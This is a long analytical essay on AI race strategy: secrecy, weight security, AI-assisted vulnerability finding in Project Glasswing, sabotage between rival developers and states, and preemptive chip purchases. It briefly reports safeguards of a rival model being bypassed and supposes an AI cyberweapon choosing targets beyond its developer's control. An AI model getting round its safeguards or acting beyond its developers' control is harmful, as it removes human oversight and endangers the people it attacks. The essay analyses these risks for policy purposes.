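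A company can also train a weaker model on the outputs of its best one and sell only the weaker model. In the simple equation for the follower, diffusion would then depend on the gap between the follower and the model on sale. If that model is *m* points below the leader's best, the resting gap grows by *m*. In the six-month example, holding back 3 points would raise the gap from 6 points to 9, but outsiders comparing public models would still measure 6. The calculation overstates the benefit if employees leak what the company holds back.

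Secrecy also slows outside feedback. Customers find failures that internal tests miss, and Taboga notes that their conversations and corrections give a company data that rivals can't easily replicate. A researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that AI developers know much less about other fields than about their own, and so have strong reasons to let outsiders find uses for their models. A leader that keeps its model internal might therefore improve quickly at AI research but learn more slowly how to apply the model to medicine or engineering.

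The effect of secrecy on hiring is harder to judge. A leader that hides its best work gives up some of the reputation that attracts talent and investment, and its researchers can't show future employers or colleagues what they have done. It could make up for this with higher pay as long as it has the money.

Secrecy also weakens outside scrutiny. One of the interviewed researchers called internal-only use a big risk factor because the public would have less information, and almost all participants favored some form of required transparency. Regulators can't respond to an ability they don't know about. Rivals can't either, so in Fudenberg and Koh's model a long delay before release can undermine an agreement to slow down.

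### Withholding for advantage and for safety

Developers sometimes withhold a model because they think its release would be dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, to let them use its hacking skills to repair software before attackers had a similar tool. According to *2028*, Firefox fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. The restriction also made the model harder to distill, but it did not fully protect later models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

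Secrecy leaves a follower less to copy whatever the leader's reason for it, so the effect on δ is the same. The motives of protecting a lead and preventing harm are also hard to separate, because companies often have both. Anthropic argues against distillation partly because it threatens the American lead and partly because copied models may lack safeguards.

A company's internal behavior is a better indication. If it thinks a model is too dangerous to use, it should restrict its own use too, and perhaps stop training stronger models. If it withholds the model from customers but runs thousands of copies on its own research, it speeds up that research while its rivals learn less, even if its concern for safety is sincere. Giving outside evaluators access would reduce secrecy about the risks without giving rivals the model.

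By the time of the Axios report, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Many employees believed the companies could not safely release their strongest models. Some thought this could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Keeping models internal could widen the lead, but holding back development would give followers time to catch up.

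## Whether AI makes a leader's systems harder to break into

A leader that keeps its methods and models secret can still lose them to an intruder. AI has become very good at finding the software flaws that intruders use. A leader can use its best model to find flaws in its own systems and then repair them, but an intruder with a similar model can look for the same flaws. How well AI protects a leader therefore depends on who finds a flaw first, how quickly the leader repairs it, and how much of the danger comes from software flaws.

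### What the leader has to protect

Model weights are the most valuable thing to steal. The American research organization RAND (2024) points out that they combine the results of all the compute, data and research that went into a model. Training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million, while running a model from that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. Customers and most staff can use a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. And because the weights take up terabytes, the owner can make them slow to copy. If the hardware that stores them can send out only one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes takes 23 days, which gives the owner time to notice.

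That kind of limit does little to protect algorithmic secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that they are scattered across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. A brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them.

### RAND's five security levels

For its work on model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal them, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attackers a system at that level could probably stop.

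| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of defense |
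| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers | Isolated storage for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Facilities cut off from outside networks, help from counterintelligence agencies |

The measures for SL5 come from *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda. The top cyber powers can run the operations in the SL4 row more than 100 times a year. SL5 concerns much rarer operations, in which a state assigns a dedicated team and immense resources to a single target. A developer that seemed close to a decisive strategic advantage would be an obvious target.

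RAND's experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed more about the strongest. Many who worked in national security said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about never became public. The lack of a known theft is therefore weak evidence that a developer's defenses work.

### How far developers had come by 2026

Leading developers do not publicly state which of these levels they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights from the research organization FAR.AI. Indirect evidence suggests that SL5 was still years away in mid-2026. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which frontier developers helped to write, was published in May. It focuses on requirements that developers must plan for years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. Some of these requirements differ greatly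 from current practice.

*AI Security Priorities* argues that companies cannot reach SL5 without a government's help, because they lack the necessary powers and have little financial reason to try. Each extra layer of protection costs much more than the one before, while much of the benefit goes to the public. A leader has a stronger motive than most companies because a theft could end its lead, but it still would not bear all the harm that the theft did to national security.

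Better AI might help design a secure facility, but it can't do much to speed up construction or the delivery of special hardware. If the leader is only months ahead, its followers may reach its present level before the facility is finished.

### Project Glasswing

AI can improve the security of software much sooner. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The 12 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organizations gained access in June. Companies based in China or Russia could not take part because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all of its models.

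*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used this unequal access as a natural experiment. Mythos Preview was far ahead of the models that the excluded companies could use. It scored 57.2 on the ExploitBench hacking test, against 21.4 for GLM-5.2. It was also the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

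Mosk counted the security flaws each company disclosed each month, usually together with a fix. He compared the 12 Glasswing launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese companies over the six months before and after the launch, and measured how much faster the Glasswing group's disclosures grew. This removes any growth common to both groups. Adding Russian companies made almost no difference, since few of them publish flaws in the international system.

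The Glasswing companies' disclosures grew by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese companies. For a company that had been disclosing 29 flaws a month, that means about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow the most damage, rose by about 150%. The increase included memory errors, which a crash can reveal, and flaws that are found by understanding how a program should behave, such as missing permission checks.

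The companies did much of the work themselves. Their own teams' credited finds rose from about four per company each month to 32. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the companies were probably not just releasing old reports. They also took no longer than before to repair flaws reported by an outside program, and Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

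Relative to 26 large companies outside China, the Glasswing companies' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and this estimate is less certain. But the comparison ends in May, before the June expansion could have given some of the 26 access. It therefore covers only the first two months, when the increase relative to Chinese companies was also smaller.

### Whether the repairs prevented attacks

Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' disclosed flaws by a month after publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. The decline was mainly in zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them.

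The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. If disclosures double while attackers exploit the same number of flaws, the share halves. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing companies disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established". His counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in the number of attacks.

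Attackers were not yet using most of the added flaws. Repairing them may still prevent later attacks, since before the launch attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days from those first six months.

Mosk's data cover disclosed flaws, so they don't show how many others remained. They also don't show whether users installed the fixes or how often attackers broke into AI developers' systems. AI developers probably benefited from the fixes, because they use software, cloud services and chips from several Glasswing companies. But a leader's followers also benefit when they use the same products. A repair to Linux protects servers in both China and the United States once their operators install it. A leader gains a bigger advantage over its followers by repairing software that only it uses, such as its own system for controlling access to model weights.

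### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mosk's estimate implies that the 13 Glasswing companies together disclosed about 470 more flaws a month than they otherwise would have. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough, because companies repair some flaws without announcing them, but it suggests that repairing the flaws could take much longer than finding them.

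The problem looks worse in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings on November 2 and marked only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the previous two months, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

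KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the ledger covers only the flaws Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects, not those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. The ledger also seems to be missing some fixes or disclosures, because VulnCheck, a security company, traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic.

The reports vary in quality. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 as not being security flaws. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), the pseudonymous main developer of the program-analysis tool radare2, describes receiving 372 reports in one email and finding no false positives. But pancake maintains more than a million lines of code as a hobby, under a policy of fixing and disclosing known flaws within 24 hours. Mozilla had over 100 developers working for about two months on a Firefox update that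 fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos.

An AI leader has the resources to make repairs on Mozilla's scale, and its models can write many of them. It can also repair its own copies of open-source code without waiting for volunteers to fix the original. It would still have to check that each change works and does not break something else.

### How long the defender's advantage lasts

The leader has to finish these repairs before the follower catches up in hacking skill. Suppose the leader's new model can find a group of flaws and the follower's model can find the same ones six months later. If the leader finds the flaws, repairs them and installs the repairs within four months, they are closed before the follower can find them, but if the work takes nine months, the follower has three months to exploit any flaws still open.

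Open-weight models lag by six to seven months in hacking, by Epoch AI's measure. That may be long enough for a well-run company to repair its own systems, but not for everyone to clear a backlog of thousands of flaws. The leader also has to search for flaws again with each new model. After the maintainer of radare2 had fixed every bug found through OpenAI's Daybreak, a similar program, Mythos found several hundred more.

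Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged in September that the head start from Mythos Preview was over. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but the score Z.ai itself reported for the model on ExploitBench, 54.4%, was also close to Mythos Preview's 57.2%.

Publishing a security fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 turned a public fix into a working exploit in as little as 12 hours (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, 2026). Firefox sends out updates weekly, so even someone who installed every update immediately could be exposed for days. Similar attempts against Google Chrome failed after the team spent about $100,000 on computing.

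Attackers and defenders both already use AI, and Ament and colleagues don't say which side it helps more overall. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* reports that in May 2026, Google confirmed the first known case of criminals using AI to find an unknown flaw and exploit it in a real attack.

How hard a leader's systems are to break into depends on how many flaws defenders leave and how good attackers are at finding them. Suppose 100 flaws would each let an intruder reach the leader's model weights, and the intruder has a 2% chance of finding any one of them, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 87%. If the leader repairs 90, the chance falls to 18%. But if better AI then raises the intruder's chance of finding each remaining flaw to 10%, the overall chance rises to 65%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a follower's progress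 can undo much of the benefit of even a thorough search.

A follower that stole the weights could also end the leader's advantage in hacking, because it would have the same model for finding flaws and could remove the model's safeguards. The leader therefore has to protect the weights of the AI it uses for defense.

### Unequal access to defensive AI

Mosk compares Anthropic's restrictions to an export control, although a private company set them. The restrictions left Chinese and Russian companies to defend their products with weaker models. If leading developers keep giving new models to selected companies first, a country's software security will depend partly on whether its companies are among them. Less secure products also make a follower's systems easier to sabotage.

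Some of the benefit reached companies outside Glasswing. Outside researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' products and are often paid for it, had no access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' code found 57% fewer flaws there than researchers without that background. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They also reported more in Chinese code, but that result is based on few researchers.

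Z.ai cited the restrictions to argue for its own, more open approach. Baptista and Chen report that the company wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed-model companies. Publishing the weights gives these defenders a better tool, but attackers can use it too.

### What finding flaws does not cure

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and only about eight consist mainly of exploiting flaws in code. The others include stolen passwords, bribery, extortion, tampered equipment and physical break-ins. Searching for software flaws therefore leaves most of the listed methods uncovered, although the count does not show which ones attackers use most.

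An employee who is allowed to use the weights may not need a security flaw to steal them. A rival can bribe or threaten that employee, or get its own agent hired. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. AI can search access records for unusual behavior, and interfaces can make copying harder, but neither can do much to stop an employee from describing a remembered method to someone else.

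Suppliers create another risk. A spy at a hardware maker can plant a weakness before the equipment reaches the leader, and the leader's AI can't inspect designs that the maker refuses to share. Even if the maker shares the full design, the factory may have built something different. RAND's standard for SL3 covers the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. If few companies can make a part, the leader may need years to replace a supplier it distrusts.

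Many organizations also install updates slowly. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that staff often have to test an update first, and may have to shut systems down to install it. Most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched. To protect people who update late, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. An AI developer can update its own servers faster than most organizations do, but it has less control over its suppliers' and contractors' computers. If a supplier holds sensitive information, an intruder may be able to take it without breaking into the developer's systems.

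## Sabotage of a rival's research

An intruder who gets into a developer's systems can damage the work there instead of copying it. In the race model, such sabotage mainly lowers *a*, the follower's own research. A state could also sabotage a rival without hacking, by bribing an employee to ruin an experiment or sending someone to cut a power line.

### What counts as sabotage

*Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economic research by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), describes sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. The saboteur expects to gain from it, which distinguishes sabotage from spite and from most punishment.

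Espionage copies a rival's work and leaves the original intact, but it can also slow the rival down. A victim that discovers a spy may shut down its systems for weeks to check what the intruder touched. This is still espionage if the spy didn't intend the delay, but it is sabotage if the spy wanted the victim to find the intrusion and panic. The victim usually can't tell which it was, and may respond as if it were sabotage.

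Lawful competition normally harms a rival only as a side effect of doing better oneself, but some legal tactics are exceptions. In the 1890s, the owner of the National Cash Register Company sent salesmen to follow competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into canceling their orders. A hard case in AI is altering the answers given to suspected copiers, as American security agencies advise. This protects a company's own product but also makes the copier's next model worse, so it is sabotage by the definition used here, even if it is legal and the copier could avoid it by not copying.

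Open war has larger aims than sabotage. In *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?*, Arquilla distinguishes preventive war, which may aim to defeat an enemy or topple its regime, from shorter, sharper uses of force meant to avoid a longer conflict. A missile strike on an empty data center would have the limited aim of sabotage, but the target country might treat it as the start of a war. Even a digital attack can raise the question of whether sabotage amounts to war. Foltz (2012) discusses one that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment alongside Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which prohibits the use of force between states.

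### When sabotage pays

In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989), workers' rewards depend on how they rank against their colleagues. A worker can then get ahead by working harder or by making the others do worse. Chowdhury and Gürtler write the worker's expected payoff as

*w* + *p*Δ − *c*,

where *w* is what a loser receives, Δ is how much more the winner receives, *p* is the chance of winning, and *c* is the cost of effort and sabotage together. More sabotage is worthwhile as long as the increase in *p*, multiplied by Δ, exceeds the extra cost. A wider gap between winning and losing therefore leads to more sabotage. Lazear recommended narrower pay gaps for this reason, although they also weaken the reward for honest work.

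Evidence from sport supports this. Amegashie (2013), in an overview also called *Sabotage in Contests*, reports that fouls increased in the Spanish football league after a win became worth three points instead of two. In AI, the gap between winning and losing would be widest if the winner gained a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals who believe this will happen have a stronger motive for sabotage, even if they are wrong.

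Sabotage is also less attractive when there are many rivals. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied groups that compete for political favors and called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. A group that improves its own campaign gets the whole benefit, but when it harms one rival, it shares the benefit with all the others.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that equally strong developers compete for one prize, and that each developer's chance of winning equals its share of their total strength.

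| Developers in the race | Chance of winning at the start | After raising its own strength by half | After halving one rival's strength | After halving every rival's strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 43% | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 14% | 10.5% | 18% |

In a race between two developers, halving the rival's strength improves a developer's chance of winning more than increasing its own strength by half. With ten developers, halving one rival's strength adds only half a percentage point to that chance, because the other eight rivals pick up most of what the victim loses. Halving the strength of all nine rivals adds about 15 times as much as halving the strength of one, for nine times as many attacks. Sabotage can therefore still be worthwhile in a crowded race if the saboteur can reach many rivals with little effort.

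Several companies are competing in AI, so if Anthropic damaged Google's research, OpenAI would also benefit. The contest between the United States and China looks more like a race of two, which gives a government more reason than a company to consider sabotage. Governments also have intelligence agencies that can carry it out. China could concentrate on three American companies, while the United States would have to slow dozens of Chinese ones.

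Saboteurs usually attack whoever is ahead, because that contestant is most likely to beat them. In a study of 1,422 judo fights that Amegashie describes, weaker fighters used illegal blocking moves more often, and mostly against stronger opponents. In laboratory contests among three people, players who led before the final round suffered the most sabotage. Players who expected this worked less hard early on to avoid being in front. An AI leader that fears sabotage may prefer to hide its lead rather than give it up.

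The strongest contestant sometimes has the most to gain from sabotage. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (2005) models an elimination contest in which the ablest player can be the only one who commits sabotage, targeting a possible future opponent. For example, the ablest of four players might sabotage the stronger player in the other semifinal in order to face the weaker one in the final.

Most of this evidence comes from sport and laboratories, because saboteurs in business and politics hide what they do. It is also weak evidence about states, which can respond to sabotage with force.

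### Stuxnet

The best-documented sabotage of another country's technology program is Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel developed to slow Iran's nuclear program. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to relying on negotiations or supporting an Israeli military strike. The software reached the plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun at high speed to enrich uranium, after several years of planning. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke. Meanwhile, operators saw recordings of normal readings, and managers blamed the breakdowns on human error.

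Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the plant's peak, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

Two months later, Albright and his co-authors called the effect significant, Dawn reported, because it delayed the plant's expansion and used up centrifuges that were hard to replace. Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. With about 9,000 installed, replacing 1,000 would have taken between a sixth and a third of the remaining materials. But the same analysis, as quoted by the Iran Times, found that Stuxnet did not delay the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium.

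Estimates of the time Iran lost vary widely. The Obama administration internally estimated that the whole sabotage program set Iran back 18 months to two years, according to the Atlantic Council's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. Skeptics replied that enrichment had steadily recovered. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and thinks the attack may even have benefited Iran on balance. The administration's estimate deserves some caution because officials were judging their own operation and had to guess how fast Iran would have progressed without the attack.

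The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the case contradicts the idea that cyberattacks are a cheap weapon for the weak. He argued that such attacks are complicated to prepare, that defense is easier than people assume, and that the attacks slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), he cites a reported $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, on top of the agencies' existing staff and equipment.

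Lindsay also points out that the planners were cautious. Stuxnet lowered the plant's efficiency but did not cause a catastrophic breakdown, which he takes as a sign that they feared discovery. The need for secrecy limited how much damage they could do. Once outsiders discovered the software, Iran received free repairs and advice from security experts around the world. Iran had also neglected simple precautions, such as changing default passwords, so the attack had only a modest effect even on a poorly defended target.

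Stuxnet did not settle the dispute over Iran's nuclear program. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes later explosions at Natanz, including one in 2020 that destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant. In June 2025, Israel and the United States openly attacked Iran's nuclear sites. By then Iran had developed its own ability to attack computers, and in 2012 it had used software that erased its victims' data.

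### Evidence from AI projects

At least one case of sabotage inside an AI company is public. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. The company did not accuse a rival of involvement.

Researchers rely on older precedents for sabotage between states. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the attacks on Iran, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. None of these targeted an AI project, and the German case happened in wartime. Barnett and Scher leave open whether there is any precedent for states sabotaging private companies.

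As with theft, a lack of known attacks would be weak evidence that none had happened. A developer may not know it has been sabotaged, since training runs often give disappointing results for ordinary reasons.

### What a leader gains by sabotaging followers

A single act of sabotage has only a temporary effect if the follower keeps learning from the leader. In the earlier example, the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 1 point a month, and the follower gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. If sabotage stops the follower's own research for six months but not its learning, the gap grows to only 6.8 points and then shrinks back to 6.

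A more destructive attack might stop all of the follower's progress for six months. The gap would then grow to 12 points, but the follower would have more to copy, so half of the increase would disappear within about five months of its recovery. To preserve the larger gap, the leader would have to keep attacking or also cut off the flow of knowledge.

Retaliation could leave the leader with a smaller lead than it had before the sabotage. Suppose the follower recovers and then stops the leader for six months in return. The follower keeps learning from the leader's existing work during that time, so the gap falls from 12 points to about 4.6, below the original 6. The leader gains nothing comparable from the follower's work while the follower is stopped, so in this model equal stoppages shrink the lead.

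Sabotaging only the closest follower also extends a leader's lead by no more than the gap between that follower and the next one. If the leader delays its closest follower by six months, but another is just two months behind that follower, its lead grows by two months.

By these calculations, sabotage is worthwhile only if the leader can repeat it, use it against many followers, and avoid serious retaliation. A company could hardly do this for long without its government's protection. A government might, but it would have to weigh the risk to its other interests, because a nuclear-armed follower could retaliate in areas other than AI.

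### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Followers may have a stronger reason to sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They conclude that other states would disable the project before it succeeded, and that knowing this would deter any state from trying.

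They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. They describe responses that escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centers and wider hostilities. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They believe MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers, though states would have to work to keep it stable.

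The comparison with MAD is imperfect because a nuclear attack is a single event that justifies retaliation, while progress toward superintelligence is gradual. Under MAIM, a state must decide to attack a country that has not attacked it. The argument works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project, damage it, and convince the leader that they would.

Rivals can probably see much of each other's AI development today. Frontier training requires many thousands of chips in large buildings, and Delaney doubts that American developers have enough security to keep China from following their technical progress. Under Barnett and Scher's stricter test, rivals must detect a dangerous project and respond within its breakout time, the time it would need to advance secretly beyond what they would tolerate.

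Noticing a rival's project could become harder if developers could reach dangerous abilities with a small amount of extra training on existing models, because there might be no large project to notice. Seeing the work is also easier than judging what it will lead to. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might watch the right project and still underestimate it.

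Rivals also have no obvious point at which to act. The leader could add computing power gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would lead NATO to shoot down an aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would. Rivals could also start with small acts of sabotage to show where their limits lie.

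The main argument that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage is that their hardware is so concentrated. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could attack it during construction.

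A determined leader might spread its training over many sites, or continue despite the damage. It would also learn what to repair from each known attack, and Barnett and Scher ask whether the saboteurs would eventually run out of methods. But Delaney points out that all these defenses take time and money, which helps rivals catch up. A leader that suspected hidden tampering might also hesitate to use its model for military purposes.

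Credibility is the weakest part of the argument. A state can display a missile without making it less effective, but if it threatens a particular cyberattack, the target can look for the flaw the attack relies on and repair it. Lindsay concludes that most imagined cyberweapons are useless for communicating threats. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but a state can safely advertise only a general ability, and the leader may not believe it has one. The ability to carry out physical strikes is the easiest to display, but such strikes are also the most likely to start a war.

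Even a rival capable of sabotage might not attempt it. Delaney thinks that China would fear American retaliation and that attacking civilian data centers would be a radical break with its past policy. The United States might also assume that China was bluffing, since China did not act on many of its earlier "final warnings". But a rival might still attack. Governments take large risks to survive, and a promise not to abuse superintelligence would be hard to believe because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

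Delaney uses his own judgment to estimate probabilities for a version of the argument in which China is the follower. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. His estimates also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and causes the delay but the United States does not back down, and some of those cases could end in a major war.

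### Whether the threat would slow the race

Some critics think the danger MAIM is meant to prevent would instead cause a race. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if the first state to build such an AI wins nearly everything, each state will rush to finish first, even with an unsafe system. Deterrence would fail because losing the race would seem as bad as being punished for trying to win it.

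If sabotage can reliably stop a project for years, rushing achieves little. But if the last stage takes only weeks and happens in secret, a leader may decide that speed is its best protection, because it could win before its rivals react. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend agreements on inspections, and rules that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services so that rivals don't attack the wrong data center. They also suggest building data centers far from cities, as governments did with missile silos.

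Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a belief in decisive strategic advantage gives states a reason for preventive war, especially if the leader cannot credibly promise restraint. The reasoning behind MAIM is similar, but the fear that makes a threat of sabotage credible could also persuade a government that sabotage is not enough and that it should go to war.

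Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium, lower than under an American government race to superintelligence. They prefer an international agreement that would halt dangerous development. In their view, even countries that had promised not to dominate each other might build unsafe AI for economic reasons.

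### When AI improves both attack and defense

Past cyberattacks have mostly supported other kinds of force and worked best when the attacker was much stronger. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, contrast Russia's operations against Georgia in 2008 with its attacks on Ukrainian communications and energy systems in 2022, from which Ukraine quickly recovered. They argue that human capacity limits such attacks, because a team can prepare only a few operations at a time and needs new methods once the victim has repaired the old flaws.

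They expect AI to remove many of these limits, and suggest comparing how fast an attacker can do damage with how fast the victim can recover. For example, a follower that can work for 60 days between successful attacks and needs six days to recover from each loses 9% of its time. If the leader's AI shortens the 60 days to ten, the loss rises to 38%. If the follower's AI then cuts recovery to one day, the loss falls back to 9%. Faster attacks therefore help the leader only if the follower's recovery does not speed up as much.

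The size of the capability gap therefore directly affects how well sabotage works. At today's lag in hacking skill, a follower can soon repair its systems using AI about as good as the AI that the leader used to attack them. With a much larger gap, the leader could cause damage faster than the follower could fix it, which would widen the gap further. AI might also make each additional attack take little effort, which would weaken Konrad's reason for restraint in a crowded race.

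The leader would still have to control any cyberweapon it released. A programming error helped to expose Stuxnet, and some American officials blamed the Israelis for the error, ProPublica reported. An AI that chose its own targets could make a larger mistake, especially if its developer could not reliably control it.

Better defense could make physical attacks more likely. If the leader's AI kept out both spies and hackers, followers would know less about the project and could no longer damage it quietly. They would still have missiles, and they would have a reason to act before the leader's defenses were ready. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney suggests not pursuing SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states. Rivals could then still use cyberattacks and would be less likely to turn to physical strikes.

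That advice conflicts with protecting model weights, since defenses weak enough to let a rival state sabotage a system may also let it steal the weights. Barnett and Scher think such a regime would need security that stops terrorists and criminals but not states, which would be hard to maintain as hacking tools spread. Hendrycks and colleagues propose letting AI inspectors examine a project and report only whether it follows the agreed limits. This could reassure rivals without exposing the leader's secrets, as long as both sides trusted the inspector.

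## Buying up chips, memory and factory capacity

A leader can slow its followers' research without sabotage by buying chips that they need. Every large order leaves fewer chips for others, whatever the buyer intends, but a purchase is preemptive only if the developer would not make it, or not at that price, unless it also hurt a rival. A developer that orders a million chips and runs them around the clock needed them. Outsiders can seldom see the motive, but they can look for signs of it, such as whether the buyer leaves chips idle, orders far more than its data centers can hold, or forbids the supplier to serve a particular competitor. Even idle chips are weak evidence, because new chips often arrive before the building that will house them is ready.

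American courts are reluctant to punish a company for bidding high. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of overpaying for alder logs to deprive it of supply. The Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiff must show that the buyer paid so much that it sold its own products below cost, and that it was likely to recover the loss later. Some AI developers lose money anyway while they grow, so this test would be hard to apply to them.

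### Why an incumbent may outbid a newcomer

In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a company that already dominates a market may pay more than a newcomer for the same thing. Their example was a patent that would let the newcomer compete. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 alone, but each company would earn 30 if the newcomer entered. The newcomer will pay up to 30 for the patent. The monopolist will pay up to 70, the amount it would lose if the newcomer entered. It therefore gets the patent for slightly more than 30, and it gains even if it never uses the invention.

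The monopolist wins whenever its profit alone exceeds the combined profit of two competitors. That is normally so, because competition pushes prices down.

The argument weakens if the newcomer could get enough chips to compete from any one of several suppliers, because the monopolist then has to outbid it at every one. With two suppliers, this costs a little over 60. With three, it costs more than 90, which exceeds the 70 at stake.

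It also weakens when several companies share the lead, as they do in AI. Suppose two established companies earn 30 each, and a third company's entry would leave each of the three with 18. Each established company would pay at most 12 to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer would pay up to 18 to get in. The established companies could outbid it only by acting together, which competition law generally forbids.

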